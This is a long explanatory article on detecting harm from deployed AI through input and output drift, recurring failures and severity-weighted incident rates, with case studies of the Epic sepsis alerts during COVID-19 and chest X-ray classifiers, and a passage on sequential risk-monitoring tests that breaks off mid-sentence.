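# Detecting harm from deployed AI through drift, recurring failures and severity-weighted incident counts

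## What drift, recurring failures and severity-weighted counts measure

An AI system can become more harmful after its release without any single dramatic failure. This can happen when its users change, its supplier updates it, or a small, untraced fault keeps recurring. Tests before release cannot rule this out because they cover only the system and its surroundings at the time of the test. To notice gradual harm, organisations have to monitor the system in use. Three signals can help them: statistical drift in the system's inputs or outputs, the same failure recurring in separate events, and an incident count that gives more weight to worse harms.

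A hypothetical example shows how differently drift, recurring failures and severity-weighted counts behave. A network of clinics uses a model to sort patients' written messages into an urgent queue, which nurses read within the hour, and a routine queue, which they read within three days. In January the service handles 20,000 messages, and 12 patients come to harm because the model sent an urgent message to the routine queue. Ten of them spend an extra day or two in pain, and the other two need treatment they would have avoided with a prompt reply. Then the clinics start closing their telephone lines, and more older patients write in. Each month is only slightly worse than the one before, but by June the service handles 25,000 messages a month and 26 patients come to harm. Twenty are harmed mildly, five moderately, and one badly enough to end up in hospital.

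A drift monitor on patients' ages would show that the share of messages from people aged 65 and over had doubled, from 20% to 40%. It would not measure harm. A nurse who compared the June case notes would find that nine of the 26 patients took blood thinners and had mentioned, in passing, a knock to the head. A doctor would want to see such a patient at once, since the knock can cause bleeding in the skull, but the model classifies a cheerful message about a small fall as routine. Most of the nine came to little harm, so each case looked minor when it was filed. A severity-weighted count would rise faster than the plain number of cases, because June's harms are more severe as well as more numerous, but it would not identify the cause.

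### Four kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in a deployed system's inputs, its outputs, or the relation between its inputs and the correct answers. Write $X$ for the input, $Y$ for the correct answer and $\hat{Y}$ for the answer the model gives. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that predict what students know, starts from the two ways of factoring the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers:

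$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

The first three kinds of drift below each change one factor and leave its partner alone. The fourth concerns the model itself.

- **Covariate shift**: $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. Older patients write in more often, but a given message from a given patient is exactly as urgent as before. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that engineers trained on daytime images and then deployed at night.
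- **Label shift**: $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. Flu becomes more common in winter, though people with flu describe it as they always did. The example comes from Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*.
- **Concept drift**: $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. A new medical guideline makes a symptom urgent that used to be routine, so the same message now has a different correct answer. Strict definitions also hold $P(X)$ fixed.
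- **Behaviour drift**: $P(\hat{Y} \mid X)$ changes. The supplier updates the model, or a server fault corrupts its output, and the same message lands in a different queue.

The nearest established term for the last of these is prediction drift. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies of monitoring, defines it as a change in $P(\hat{Y})$, the overall mix of answers. That mix also changes when the inputs change, so it can't isolate a change in the model. Isolating one requires resubmitting the same inputs and comparing the answers.

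A real change can fit more than one category in this scheme. Label shift usually changes $P(Y \mid X)$ too, because a cough is more likely to be flu in flu season. Flu season also brings more coughs, which a monitor on inputs will register as covariate shift. Staff can test for a change in $P(X)$ with inputs alone, but a test for concept drift needs correct answers, which may arrive months later or never. A test on inputs supports a finding of covariate shift only if $P(Y \mid X)$ stayed the same, an assumption that Dolin and colleagues describe as typically unverifiable without explicit testing.

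### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

Because of this gap, Dolin and colleagues propose two tests. The first checks whether the data distribution differs between the period before deployment and a later time. The second checks whether performance $M$ has fallen by more than a tolerance $\tau$ ($M_{t_0} - M_{t_1} > \tau$). The user chooses $\tau$ to match a drop that matters clinically. A harmful shift is a drift that raises a chosen measure of loss above its accepted level, so only the second test checks for it directly.

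Harmless drift is common, and large samples make it easy to detect. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from credit scoring, where banks have long monitored the models that predict whether borrowers will default. A bank builds its model on 100,000 customers, 50% of them men, and later checks another 100,000, 50.5% of them men. A standard test of whether the two distributions match gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the bank would conclude at any usual significance level that the population had changed, even though no practitioner would care about a change this small.

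Even a large drift can have several explanations with different remedies. In a hypothetical example from Leest and colleagues, page visits by younger users of a shopping site suddenly drop, triggering an alert on the model that predicts which customers will leave. If a marketing campaign for older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, the engineers should wait. If a rival's sale has changed how younger users behave, the engineers need to retrain the model. If someone changed a data format upstream, the model is receiving bad data and the engineers need to repair the pipeline. The alert looks the same in all three cases, so the engineers can tell them apart only by checking campaign calendars, error logs and market news.

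Some cases are harder to classify than the literature suggests. du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that enters a market and checks everybody's credit file, so that every customer gains one recorded enquiry. A model that counts enquiries as a sign of risk will now overrate everyone's risk, and people could lose loans over it. This is concept drift, because the same number of recorded enquiries now indicates a different level of risk, but the paper treats it as a disturbance with no real effect on the model's accuracy.

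Harm without drift takes more forms. The clinics' fault with head injuries was already present in January and can keep hurting people even if nothing changes. If use doubles while the rate of harm stays constant, twice as many people are harmed, but every distribution looks the same. Concept drift in the strict sense does not change the inputs, so a monitor that checks only inputs will miss it. Overall accuracy may also hold steady while it falls for one group of patients and improves for another. The cause may lie outside the model, as when nurses on a short-staffed ward stop reading the routine queue on time.

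### The population stability index

The population stability index, or PSI, is the drift statistic that banks use most, and medical AI has taken it up. It compares two batches of data. The analyst divides a variable into $k$ bins, takes the share $q_j$ of cases in each bin at the time of development and the share $p_j$ now, and computes

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_j}{q_j}\right)$$

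The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative, and the sum is zero only when every share is unchanged. Here is the calculation for the ages of the clinics' patients.

| Age | January share ($q_j$) | June share ($p_j$) | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.080 |
| 40 to 64 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.001 |
| 65 and over | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.139 |
| **PSI** | | | **0.22** |

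The usual rule of thumb is that a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 needs a closer look, and a higher value suggests that the model needs rebuilding. The clinics' value of 0.22 therefore needs a closer look. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, instead sets the upper threshold at 0.2, which makes 0.22 a "significant change".

The thresholds of 0.10 and 0.25 have little justification. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace them to a 1994 text on credit scoring by Lewis, who offered them in an example without stating a statistical hypothesis. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that practitioners use the thresholds without considering how often they raise a false alarm or miss a real change.

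The main problem with the PSI is its sensitivity to sample size. When nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of cases $n$ follows, for large $n$, a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, so chance alone produces an average PSI of about $(k-1)/n$. With ten bins and 50 cases that is 0.18, well within the range that calls for a closer look, even though the population hasn't changed. With three bins and 25,000 messages it is less than 0.0001, so the clinics' 0.22 is certainly not noise. Potgieter and colleagues also object that in samples of 500 the index almost never reaches 0.25 when the true value is 0.1. That objection seems to be about Lewis's threshold, since a large sample estimates the true value well and 0.1 is below 0.25.

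A smaller problem arises when a bin is empty, because the logarithm is then undefined and the usual formula gives infinity. Potgieter and colleagues write the formula so that it skips empty bins, so the disappearance of a whole group adds to the total only through the bins that grew. They propose a replacement in which the user states in advance the largest tolerable change in any bin, such as five percentage points, and the alarm threshold is then set to suit the sample size. This makes the user's judgement explicit, but it is still a judgement about inputs. Du Pisanie and colleagues state that the statistics they review do not measure how a change affects the model's predictions.

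### Incidents, near misses and exposure

Counting harm directly avoids that problem, provided people agree on what to count. The most widely used definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, whether physical or mental, to their human rights or other rights protected by law, to critical infrastructure or property, or to communities and the environment. An AI hazard is a situation of the same kind that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so.

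A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, and under this scheme it counts as a hazard. If the model misfiles a message about chest pain but a nurse happens to open it ten minutes later, that is a near miss. The fault is the same as in a case where the patient ends up in hospital, so an organisation that records only incidents discards evidence about its own system.

A recurring failure mode is a fault that appears in several events with the same cause or circumstances. "Failure mode" is a term from reliability engineering, where analysts list the ways a machine can fail and the causes and effects of each. Finding a recurring one requires records that describe circumstances, because a tally by severity would mix the clinics' nine head injuries with the other mild cases. It doesn't require a denominator. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*,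 use incident narratives to classify causes and decline to compute rates from them.

Calculating a rate requires knowing the exposure, which is the amount of use in which harm could have occurred. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring it in miles, task-hours or calls to software tools, depending on the system. They also point out that operators rarely record exposure, so most published figures on AI failures are counts rather than rates. The clinics' cases more than doubled, from 12 in January to 26 in June, while the rate per 10,000 messages rose 73%, from 6.0 to 10.4.

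Severity is how bad a harm is, and a severity scale grades it in ordered levels. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a companion piece to the definitions, lists severity alongside other dimensions of harm, including how many people it affects, whether it can be reversed and whether it is likely to recur. A single scale has to combine some of these or leave them out. Perset and Aranda require death, serious harm to health or something comparably grave for an incident to count as serious, but they add that seriousness depends heavily on context and that each jurisdiction may define it differently. They also allow that small incidents can add up to a serious one, which is why the definition includes a "series of events".

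That wording allows for a standing condition, meaning a continuing harm spread over many people with no clear start, end or single event. An example would be a chat assistant that leaves millions of users slightly worse informed. Such a harm is easier to include in a definition than in a count, because it must be divided into units before it can be counted.

### The severity-weighted rate

Suppose a scale has $K$ levels. Let $n_k$ be the number of incidents at level $k$, $w_k$ the weight attached to that level, and $E$ the exposure. The severity-weighted rate is

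$$R = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, n_k$$

If the clinics weight mild, moderate and severe harm at 1, 5 and 25, January's rate is $(10 \times 1 + 2 \times 5)/20{,}000$, or 10 points per 10,000 messages. June's rate is $(20 \times 1 + 5 \times 5 + 1 \times 25)/25{,}000$, or 28 points per 10,000 messages. The weighted rate nearly tripled, while the unweighted rate rose 73%.

The rate depends on three judgements that the final figure doesn't show. The first is what counts as an event. If in June the nurses also begin to log misfiled messages that they caught in time, and 40 of these are added at half a point each, the rate rises to 36 although no more patients have been harmed. The second is which level each event gets. The patient in hospital accounts for 25 of June's 70 points, and if a reviewer called that case moderate because the stay was short, the rate would fall to 20. The third is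 how much each level weighs. With weights of 1, 2 and 4, the same events give a rate of 7 in January and 13.6 in June, so the rise shrinks from 2.8-fold to 1.9-fold. The data don't favour either set of weights. The original weights imply that 25 patients with an extra day of pain are as bad as one in hospital, while the alternative weights imply that four are, and the clinics ought to be able to say which they believe.

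The formula is still useful. Using an unweighted count is also a choice of weights, with every weight set to 1. A clinic that keeps its rules fixed from month to month can learn something from the trend, even if the level means little. Comparisons between organisations are much less reliable, because each will have made its own three judgements.

### False alarms and delay

A monitor raises an alarm when any of these signals crosses a threshold. Its false alarm rate is the probability that it raises an alarm when the kind of change it looks for has not occurred. For example, an alarm over the clinics' age mix is correct if the monitor tracks inputs, but false if it tracks harm and the older patients are not being harmed. Detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between the start of a harmful change and the alarm.

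With a given stream of data, lowering one raises the other. Suppose a small service sees 50 cases a week, computes the PSI over ten equal bins and sets its alarm threshold at 0.25. In simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, 23.6% of samples of 50 crossed that threshold when the population had not changed. Weekly checks would therefore give about 12 false alarms a year. If the staff instead pool two weeks of data and check samples of 100, the rate drops to 0.9% per check, or roughly one false alarm every four and a half years.

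Pooled samples take longer to detect a real shift in the population. For a moderate shift, with a true index of 0.1, 54.6% of the samples of 50 crossed the alarm line, but only 25.1% of the samples of 100 did. If successive samples are independent, the average wait for an alarm rises from about two weeks to about eight. Raising the alarm line also reduces false alarms but delays detection, because the monitor then fires only if the change is larger or a sample exaggerates it by chance. Sequential tests, which re-examine the evidence as each case arrives while capping the overall risk of a false alarm, can improve the trade-off between false alarms and delay but can't eliminate it.

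The right balance between false alarms and late ones depends on how much harm each does. Leest and colleagues list alert fatigue among practitioners' main complaints, because badly calibrated thresholds produce so many false alarms that real failures are hard to spot. Some delay is unavoidable whatever the threshold. A bank that predicts defaults over 12 months must wait 12 months to see whether it was right, and banks monitor the make-up of their customers largely because they can do so in the meantime.

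### What NIST found in 2026

The most systematic account of how organisations cope with all this comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published in March as NIST AI 800-4, drew on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and on a review of 87 papers. The workshops brought in federal staff, academics, model developers and companies that deploy AI. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements, and excerpts from the papers, into six categories of monitoring:

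- functionality (whether the system still works as intended)
- operations (whether the service runs consistently)
- human factors (how people and the system interact)
- security
- compliance
- large-scale impacts

Rao and colleagues place drift under functionality, one of their six categories, and list detecting it as a barrier. One participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Another barrier in that category is the lack of ground truth, meaning reliable correct answers to compare with the system's output. Participants also wanted baselines from the start of deployment and agreed thresholds for acting on a deviation. Without these, there is nothing to compare a drift statistic with and no agreed point at which to act on it. Across all six categories, the review found no trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods, and it describes validated methods as still at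 an early stage. Some participants did not know what to measure, and others did not know what to do after finding an anomaly.

This is evidence about what practitioners find difficult, and it can't show how often monitoring fails or which methods work. The workshops weren't recorded, and the quotations come from notes. The evidence on drift is thin. Rao and colleagues say their findings are particularly relevant to frontier generative systems, but their passage on detecting drift cites only Dolin and colleagues, whose paper covers predictive models in medicine and explicitly excludes large language models. Dolin and colleagues say they limited the scope because monitoring remains unsolved even for these simpler systems. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

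## Sepsis alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Early treatment can save lives, so many US hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk and alerts staff when it is high. The health-records company Epic Systems released one such model, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* (2021), the model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. The university's hospital set its alert threshold for inpatients at 6, and many others used 5 or 6. In spring 2020, COVID-19 changed the mix of patients within weeks.

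### More alerts from fewer patients

For *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) collected the model's scores at hospitals in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned the hospitals by the date of each one's first COVID-19 case, applied a threshold of 6 at every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Their figures therefore show how many alerts this uniform rule would have produced, and nurses at a particular hospital may have seen more or fewer.

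| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at larger hospitals, but the change varied among smaller ones.

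The share rose partly because hospitals cancelled elective surgery, which emptied beds of relatively healthy people. Wong, Cao and colleagues think that these cancellations and the more serious illness of the remaining patients can together explain the rise. The cancellations alone can't explain it, because even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts spread over 6,634 patients would give a share of 14%. Reaching 21% took another 410 alerts a day, so the hospitals must have been treating more people who were very ill, or whom the model scored as very ill.

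The table also shows that the choice of metric matters. One week after the first case, the number of alerts was still well inside its range for the previous nine weeks (863 to 983 a day), so a monitor on alert volume would not have detected a change. The share of patients with an alert was already outside its range. The population stability index shows the change less clearly. Computed over two bins, alert and no alert, it is 0.10 for the comparison three weeks before and after, which barely reaches the usual rule-of-thumb threshold for a closer look.

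### Why Michigan paused the alerts

Nurses at the University of Michigan noticed the change without using a drift statistic. They reported that the volume of sepsis alerts felt untenable, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious in their letter *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They attribute the alerts to changes in patients' demographics and say that the pandemic "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". The change in demographics is covariate shift, while the change in what a fever indicates is concept drift, because a feverish patient in April 2020 was more likely than before to have a virus. They give no data for either claim, although one of them chaired the committee that switched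 the model off.

Wong, Cao and colleagues are more cautious. They did not evaluate the model's accuracy, so they can't tell whether the extra alerts were false. Many may have been correct in a loose sense, since more than a quarter of the patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died. Even an accurate alert can burden staff who have no time to respond, or prompt the wrong response, because many hospitals designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections. Karandeep Singh, who headed Michigan's clinical AI committee, is an author of both papers, so they probably differ only in emphasis. The difference still matters for monitoring, because false alerts would mean the model needs repair, while correct ones would mean the hospital needs more staff or a different procedure.

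### From more alerts to harm

Extra alerts could harm patients. When more patients cross the threshold, each nurse has more alerts to answer, and many of these are false or concern patients whom doctors are already treating. Nurses may then give each alert less time or begin to dismiss them, so a patient who is developing sepsis may wait longer for antibiotics.

The evidence covers only the start of this sequence. Wong, Cao and colleagues counted alerts, and the nurses' complaints support the claim that the volume strained staff. But the study "does not quantify alert fatigue", as Singh said in a quote published by the University of Michigan. The researchers also did not measure how quickly nurses responded, how many cases of sepsis they missed, or whether any patient was injured. The study therefore provides no incidents for a severity-weighted count, even if patients were harmed.

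The model had also performed badly before the pandemic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan, which a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) dates to ten months in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model missed 1,709 (67%) of those cases. It sent alerts for 18% of patients, about one in eight of whom had sepsis. A drift monitor that took 2019 as its baseline would have treated this performance as normal.

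Switching the alerts off also carried a risk because it removed true warnings along with false ones. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024), a meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies of mortality and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments used sepsis alerts. This association covers many alert systems and may not hold for the Epic model. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) tested the model's first version in two county emergency departments and concluded that random alerts would be about as good as the model at identifying patients without sepsis. The pause at Michigan may have done little harm, but the alert counts are not enough to determine that.

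### How treatment hides the outcome

Even if researchers had measured accuracy in 2020, they would have struggled to interpret it, because an alert can change the outcome they would use to judge it:

1. The model flags a patient who is developing sepsis.
2. A doctor responds to the alert and treats the patient early.
3. The treatment works, and the patient never meets the criteria for sepsis.
4. The record now contains an alert and no sepsis, so an evaluator counts a false alarm.

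A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 50 patients will develop sepsis unless staff intervene, and the model flags 40 of them along with 60 patients who were never at risk. If staff ignore the alerts, the record will show that 40 of the 100 alerts were correct (40%) and that the model caught 40 of 50 cases (80%). If staff respond and prevent sepsis in 30 of the 40, the record will show that 10 of the 100 alerts were correct (10%) and that the model caught 10 of 20 cases (50%). The model is the same in both scenarios, and its recorded performance is lower in the second only because staff prevented 30 cases.

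A monitor that tracks recorded accuracy would therefore raise an alarm because the alerts had started to work. Retraining the model on these records could teach it that patients like the 30 are at low risk. It would then stop flagging them, and they would miss the treatment that had kept the 30 well.

Something similar can happen across a whole population. In the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson and colleagues describe a model of cardiovascular risk in England whose predictions became less accurate over time. The most likely reason was that more people were taking statins, which lower that risk.

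Feedback can also make a model look better than it is. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. They counted a patient as septic if the record showed organ dysfunction together with orders for a culture and antibiotics, which they took as signs of a suspected infection. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders. A patient whose organ dysfunction has another cause may then be counted as septic, which makes the alert look correct.

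Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They note that sepsis rates stayed in line with historical rates after the new version went live, which is evidence against a large effect from the change of model. It is weaker evidence about alerts in general, because all four systems had used the first version's alerts before the switch, so if alerts were adding diagnoses, they would have done so in both periods.

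The first version had another feedback loop because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who already suspected sepsis could raise a patient's score by prescribing for it, and the model would then "predict" what the doctor already suspected. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), the researchers in the Michigan validation dealt with this by discarding scores from after a clinician had intervened and using a definition of sepsis closer to the official one. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without. An AUC of 50% is chance. Epic had reported 76–83%, but the researchers obtained 63%.

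Using treatment to define sepsis creates another blind spot. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that patients who never received cultures and antibiotics can't appear in their data as cases. If the model doesn't issue an alert, and staff also miss the infection and never treat it, the evaluation records no sepsis and no error, so it misses the failure a hospital would most want to find.

A hospital can avoid some of these problems by running a model silently, so that it produces scores that nobody sees. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this before a model goes into use in a new setting. It is much harder once the model is in use. Wong, Currey and colleagues wanted to test both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

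### Chest X-rays: drift without a fall in accuracy

A monitor that checks only a model's inputs and outputs works without a record of outcomes, so treatment can't distort its results in this way. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested such monitors on 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The experiments used a classifier that looked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia.

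Their most sensitive monitor generally compared 500 images drawn from one 30-day period with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap in between. The researchers lengthened the periods when the pandemic left too few images. A neural network compressed each image to 512 numbers, to which they added the classifier's 14 outputs. They computed the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two sets of data. To see whether the distance could be due to chance, they repeatedly shuffled the images between the two samples and recomputed it. A p-value below 0.05 counted as drift.

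The classifier's average AUC barely changed during the first wave of COVID-19, but the monitor detected both the arrival of the disease and the end of the first wave, with a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor proxy for drift and recommend monitoring inputs as well. The result also matters for detecting harm, because it shows that a drift alarm doesn't reliably indicate a loss of accuracy.

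The stable AUC doesn't prove the drift was harmless. None of the 14 labels stood for COVID-19, so the AUC could not measure how well the classifier handled the new disease. A program had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can make such labels unreliable. An average over 14 findings can also hide a change in one of them. When the researchers simulated a shift towards patients from one hospital site, the average scores changed by less than 3%, while the scores for individual findings were more sensitive.

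In other simulations, drift was easier to detect in some patient groups than in others. Kore and colleagues compared samples of 4,000 chest X-rays after replacing part of one sample with images from a single group of patients. The monitor detected the change when 5% of the sample was replaced with images from patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed 30% for patients aged 65 and over. The researchers could not explain the difference. When they added images from men instead, the monitor needed 40% with samples of 4,000 and never detected the drift with samples of 500. A small provider may need months to take 4,000 chest X-rays. Checking more often would add false alarms because the researchers did not correct their p-values for repeated testing.

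Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed a drift that could not affect the classifier at all. The last step of a typical image classifier turns an internal summary of the image, $h$, into scores $z$ by a linear formula:

$$z = Wh + b$$

If $W\delta = 0$, then $W(h+\delta) + b = Wh + b$, so adding $\delta$ to the summary doesn't change any score. The researchers studied five scores in their two chest X-ray models, whose summaries had 1,024 dimensions, so a summary can move in 1,019 independent directions without changing those scores. They made six changes of this kind. A monitor on a compressed form of the summary raised an alarm for all six, and a monitor on the scores raised none.

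The researchers also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, for example with blur, noise or lower resolution. The monitor on the summary raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the monitor on the scores in 52%. The summary was no better than a guess based on average harm at predicting how much a change would worsen the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. The shift in the model's average predicted probability was the best predictor. For losses in AUC, however, a measure based on the summary was the best predictor, so the choice of monitor depends on the kind of loss a hospital cares about. Both models fell below the accuracy standard that the researchers had set in advance, and the researchers make no claim about clinical safety.

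### Clinical monitoring in 2025 and 2026

Wong, Currey and colleagues report that by August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of Epic's sepsis model, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. The second version performs better, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. It still produces many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the hospital encounters it flags involve sepsis. Staff who reviewed every score above that threshold would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that develops within 12 hours.

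The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital can't simply adopt another's threshold. The study covered only the period just after each launch, so it can't show whether performance later declined. Each hospital has to keep checking its own results to find that out.

Correct answers, or labels, are costly to obtain, so Dolin and colleagues propose to make such checks affordable by collecting labels only when they matter most. A hospital would test for a fall in performance only after a test on the data had found a change. If performance had fallen too far, the hospital would look for the patients most affected and collect more labels from that group. To reduce the number of labels needed, it could ask doctors to review the most informative cases first and analyse the results as they came in.

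The proposal uses few resources and would replace the occasional manual checks that Dolin and colleagues criticise. But a search that begins only when the data change would not have exposed the sepsis model's poor accuracy in 2019, unless the hospital had tested the model against an absolute standard at the start. Tests that track loss directly do not depend on a change in the inputs. Neither approach corrects labels that treatment has altered, and more of these labels would only make a hospital more confident in the wrong answer.

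The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked for this kind of monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite its guidelines for software that counts as a medical device, which emphasise continued evaluation and statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, and few registered AI tools had surveillance plans, which suggests that most manufacturers had not acted on it.

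The FDA also collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. These reports can reveal a device that repeatedly fails in the same way, but they are poorly suited to detecting gradual harm, because somebody has to notice an event and connect it with the device. If a tired nurse dismisses the one true alert among 30, the software has worked as designed and the chart shows only that the antibiotics were late. The reports also don't show how much a device is used, so they can't provide a rate of harm. At Michigan, the hospital acted after nurses complained about the number of alerts, without waiting for a patient to be injured.

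## A test that raises an alarm only when harm increases

The chest X-ray monitors raised alarms while the classifier's accuracy barely changed, and no one could tell from the sepsis alert counts whether patients were worse off. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) proposes a test that raises an alarm only when a change in the data makes the model's errors more frequent or more severe. Several later methods build on it, including two for services that have few or no correct answers to check the model's outputs against.

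### Two bounds and a tolerance

The user first chooses a loss, which is a number that grades each answer against the correct one. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk is the expected loss on data from a given source. Write $R_S$ for the risk on reference data from before deployment and $R_T$ for the risk on live data. The test decides between two hypotheses:

$$H_0: R_T \le R_S + \varepsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1: R_T > R_S + \varepsilon$$

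The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest increase in risk that the user will accept. Nobody knows either risk exactly, so the test works with bounds on both:

1. Take the average loss on a labelled reference sample and add a margin for sampling error. This gives an upper bound $U$ on $R_S$.
2. Each time a live case receives its correct answer, compute a lower bound $L_t$ on $R_T$ from all $t$ live cases so far.
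3. Raise an alarm if $L_t > U + \varepsilon$.

The alarm therefore sounds only when the lowest plausible live risk, $L_t$, exceeds the highest plausible reference risk, $U$, by more than the tolerance. If $U$ is too low with probability at most $\delta_S$, and $L_t$ is ever too high with probability at most $\delta_T$, the probability of ever having a false alarm is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$.

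The guarantee holds for any type of drift, and the test can detect even strict concept drift if the drift raises the loss. It requires independent cases, a loss with a fixed maximum, and correct answers from a representative sample of live cases. If those answers arrive late, the alarm will be late too. A record that treatment has altered, as in the sepsis example, will make this test unreliable, as it would any other test.

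The user can also replace the comparison with a fixed limit, for example by raising an alarm when accuracy drops below 80%. This would suit a model that was poor from the start, like Epic's first sepsis model.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

An ordinary 95% bound is wrong 5% of the time if the analyst fixes the sample size in advance and checks the result once. In monitoring, staff check repeatedly, and any one check can raise a false alarm. If they run a separate 5% test on each month's new cases, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. If they instead test all the cases to date each month, the chance still grows, but more slowly because successive tests share data.

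Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this with simulated yes-or-no outcomes and a standard lower bound that should fail 10% of the time. When they computed the bound once, at a fixed sample size, it met its target. When they recomputed it as the data came in, up to 1,000 outcomes, it had soon failed at least once in more than 10% of runs.

A simple remedy is to divide the error budget between the looks. The sum of $1/k^2$ over all whole numbers $k$ is $\pi^2/6$, so an analyst who gives look $k$ the share

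$$\delta_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2}\cdot\frac{\delta}{k^2}$$

never spends more than $\delta$ in total, however long the monitor runs.

Here is a simplified example. Take the upper bound on the reference risk as 0.10 and the tolerance as 0.05, so that the alarm line is 0.15. The whole 5% budget goes to the live side. The staff label 100 new cases before each look, and the average live loss is 0.25 every time. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any loss between 0 and 1, gives the lower bound at look $k$:

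$$L_k = 0.25 - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta_k)}{2 \times 100k}}$$

| Look | Labels so far | Share of error budget spent ($\delta_k$) | Margin | Lower bound | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.04% | 0.132 | 0.118 | No |
| 2 | 200 | 0.76% | 0.110 | 0.140 | No |
| 3 | 300 | 0.34% | 0.097 | 0.153 | Yes |

The observed loss was already well above the alarm line at the first look, so the other 200 labels were needed only to meet the guarantee. Smaller increases take far more labels to detect. If the observed loss were 0.18, the alarm would come at the 66th look, after 6,600 labels.

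### Confidence sequences

Splitting the budget in this way is wasteful, because it treats the looks as unrelated when most of the data at the third look were already there at the second. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use confidence sequences, which Darling and Robbins introduced to statistics in 1967. For a lower bound, the requirement is

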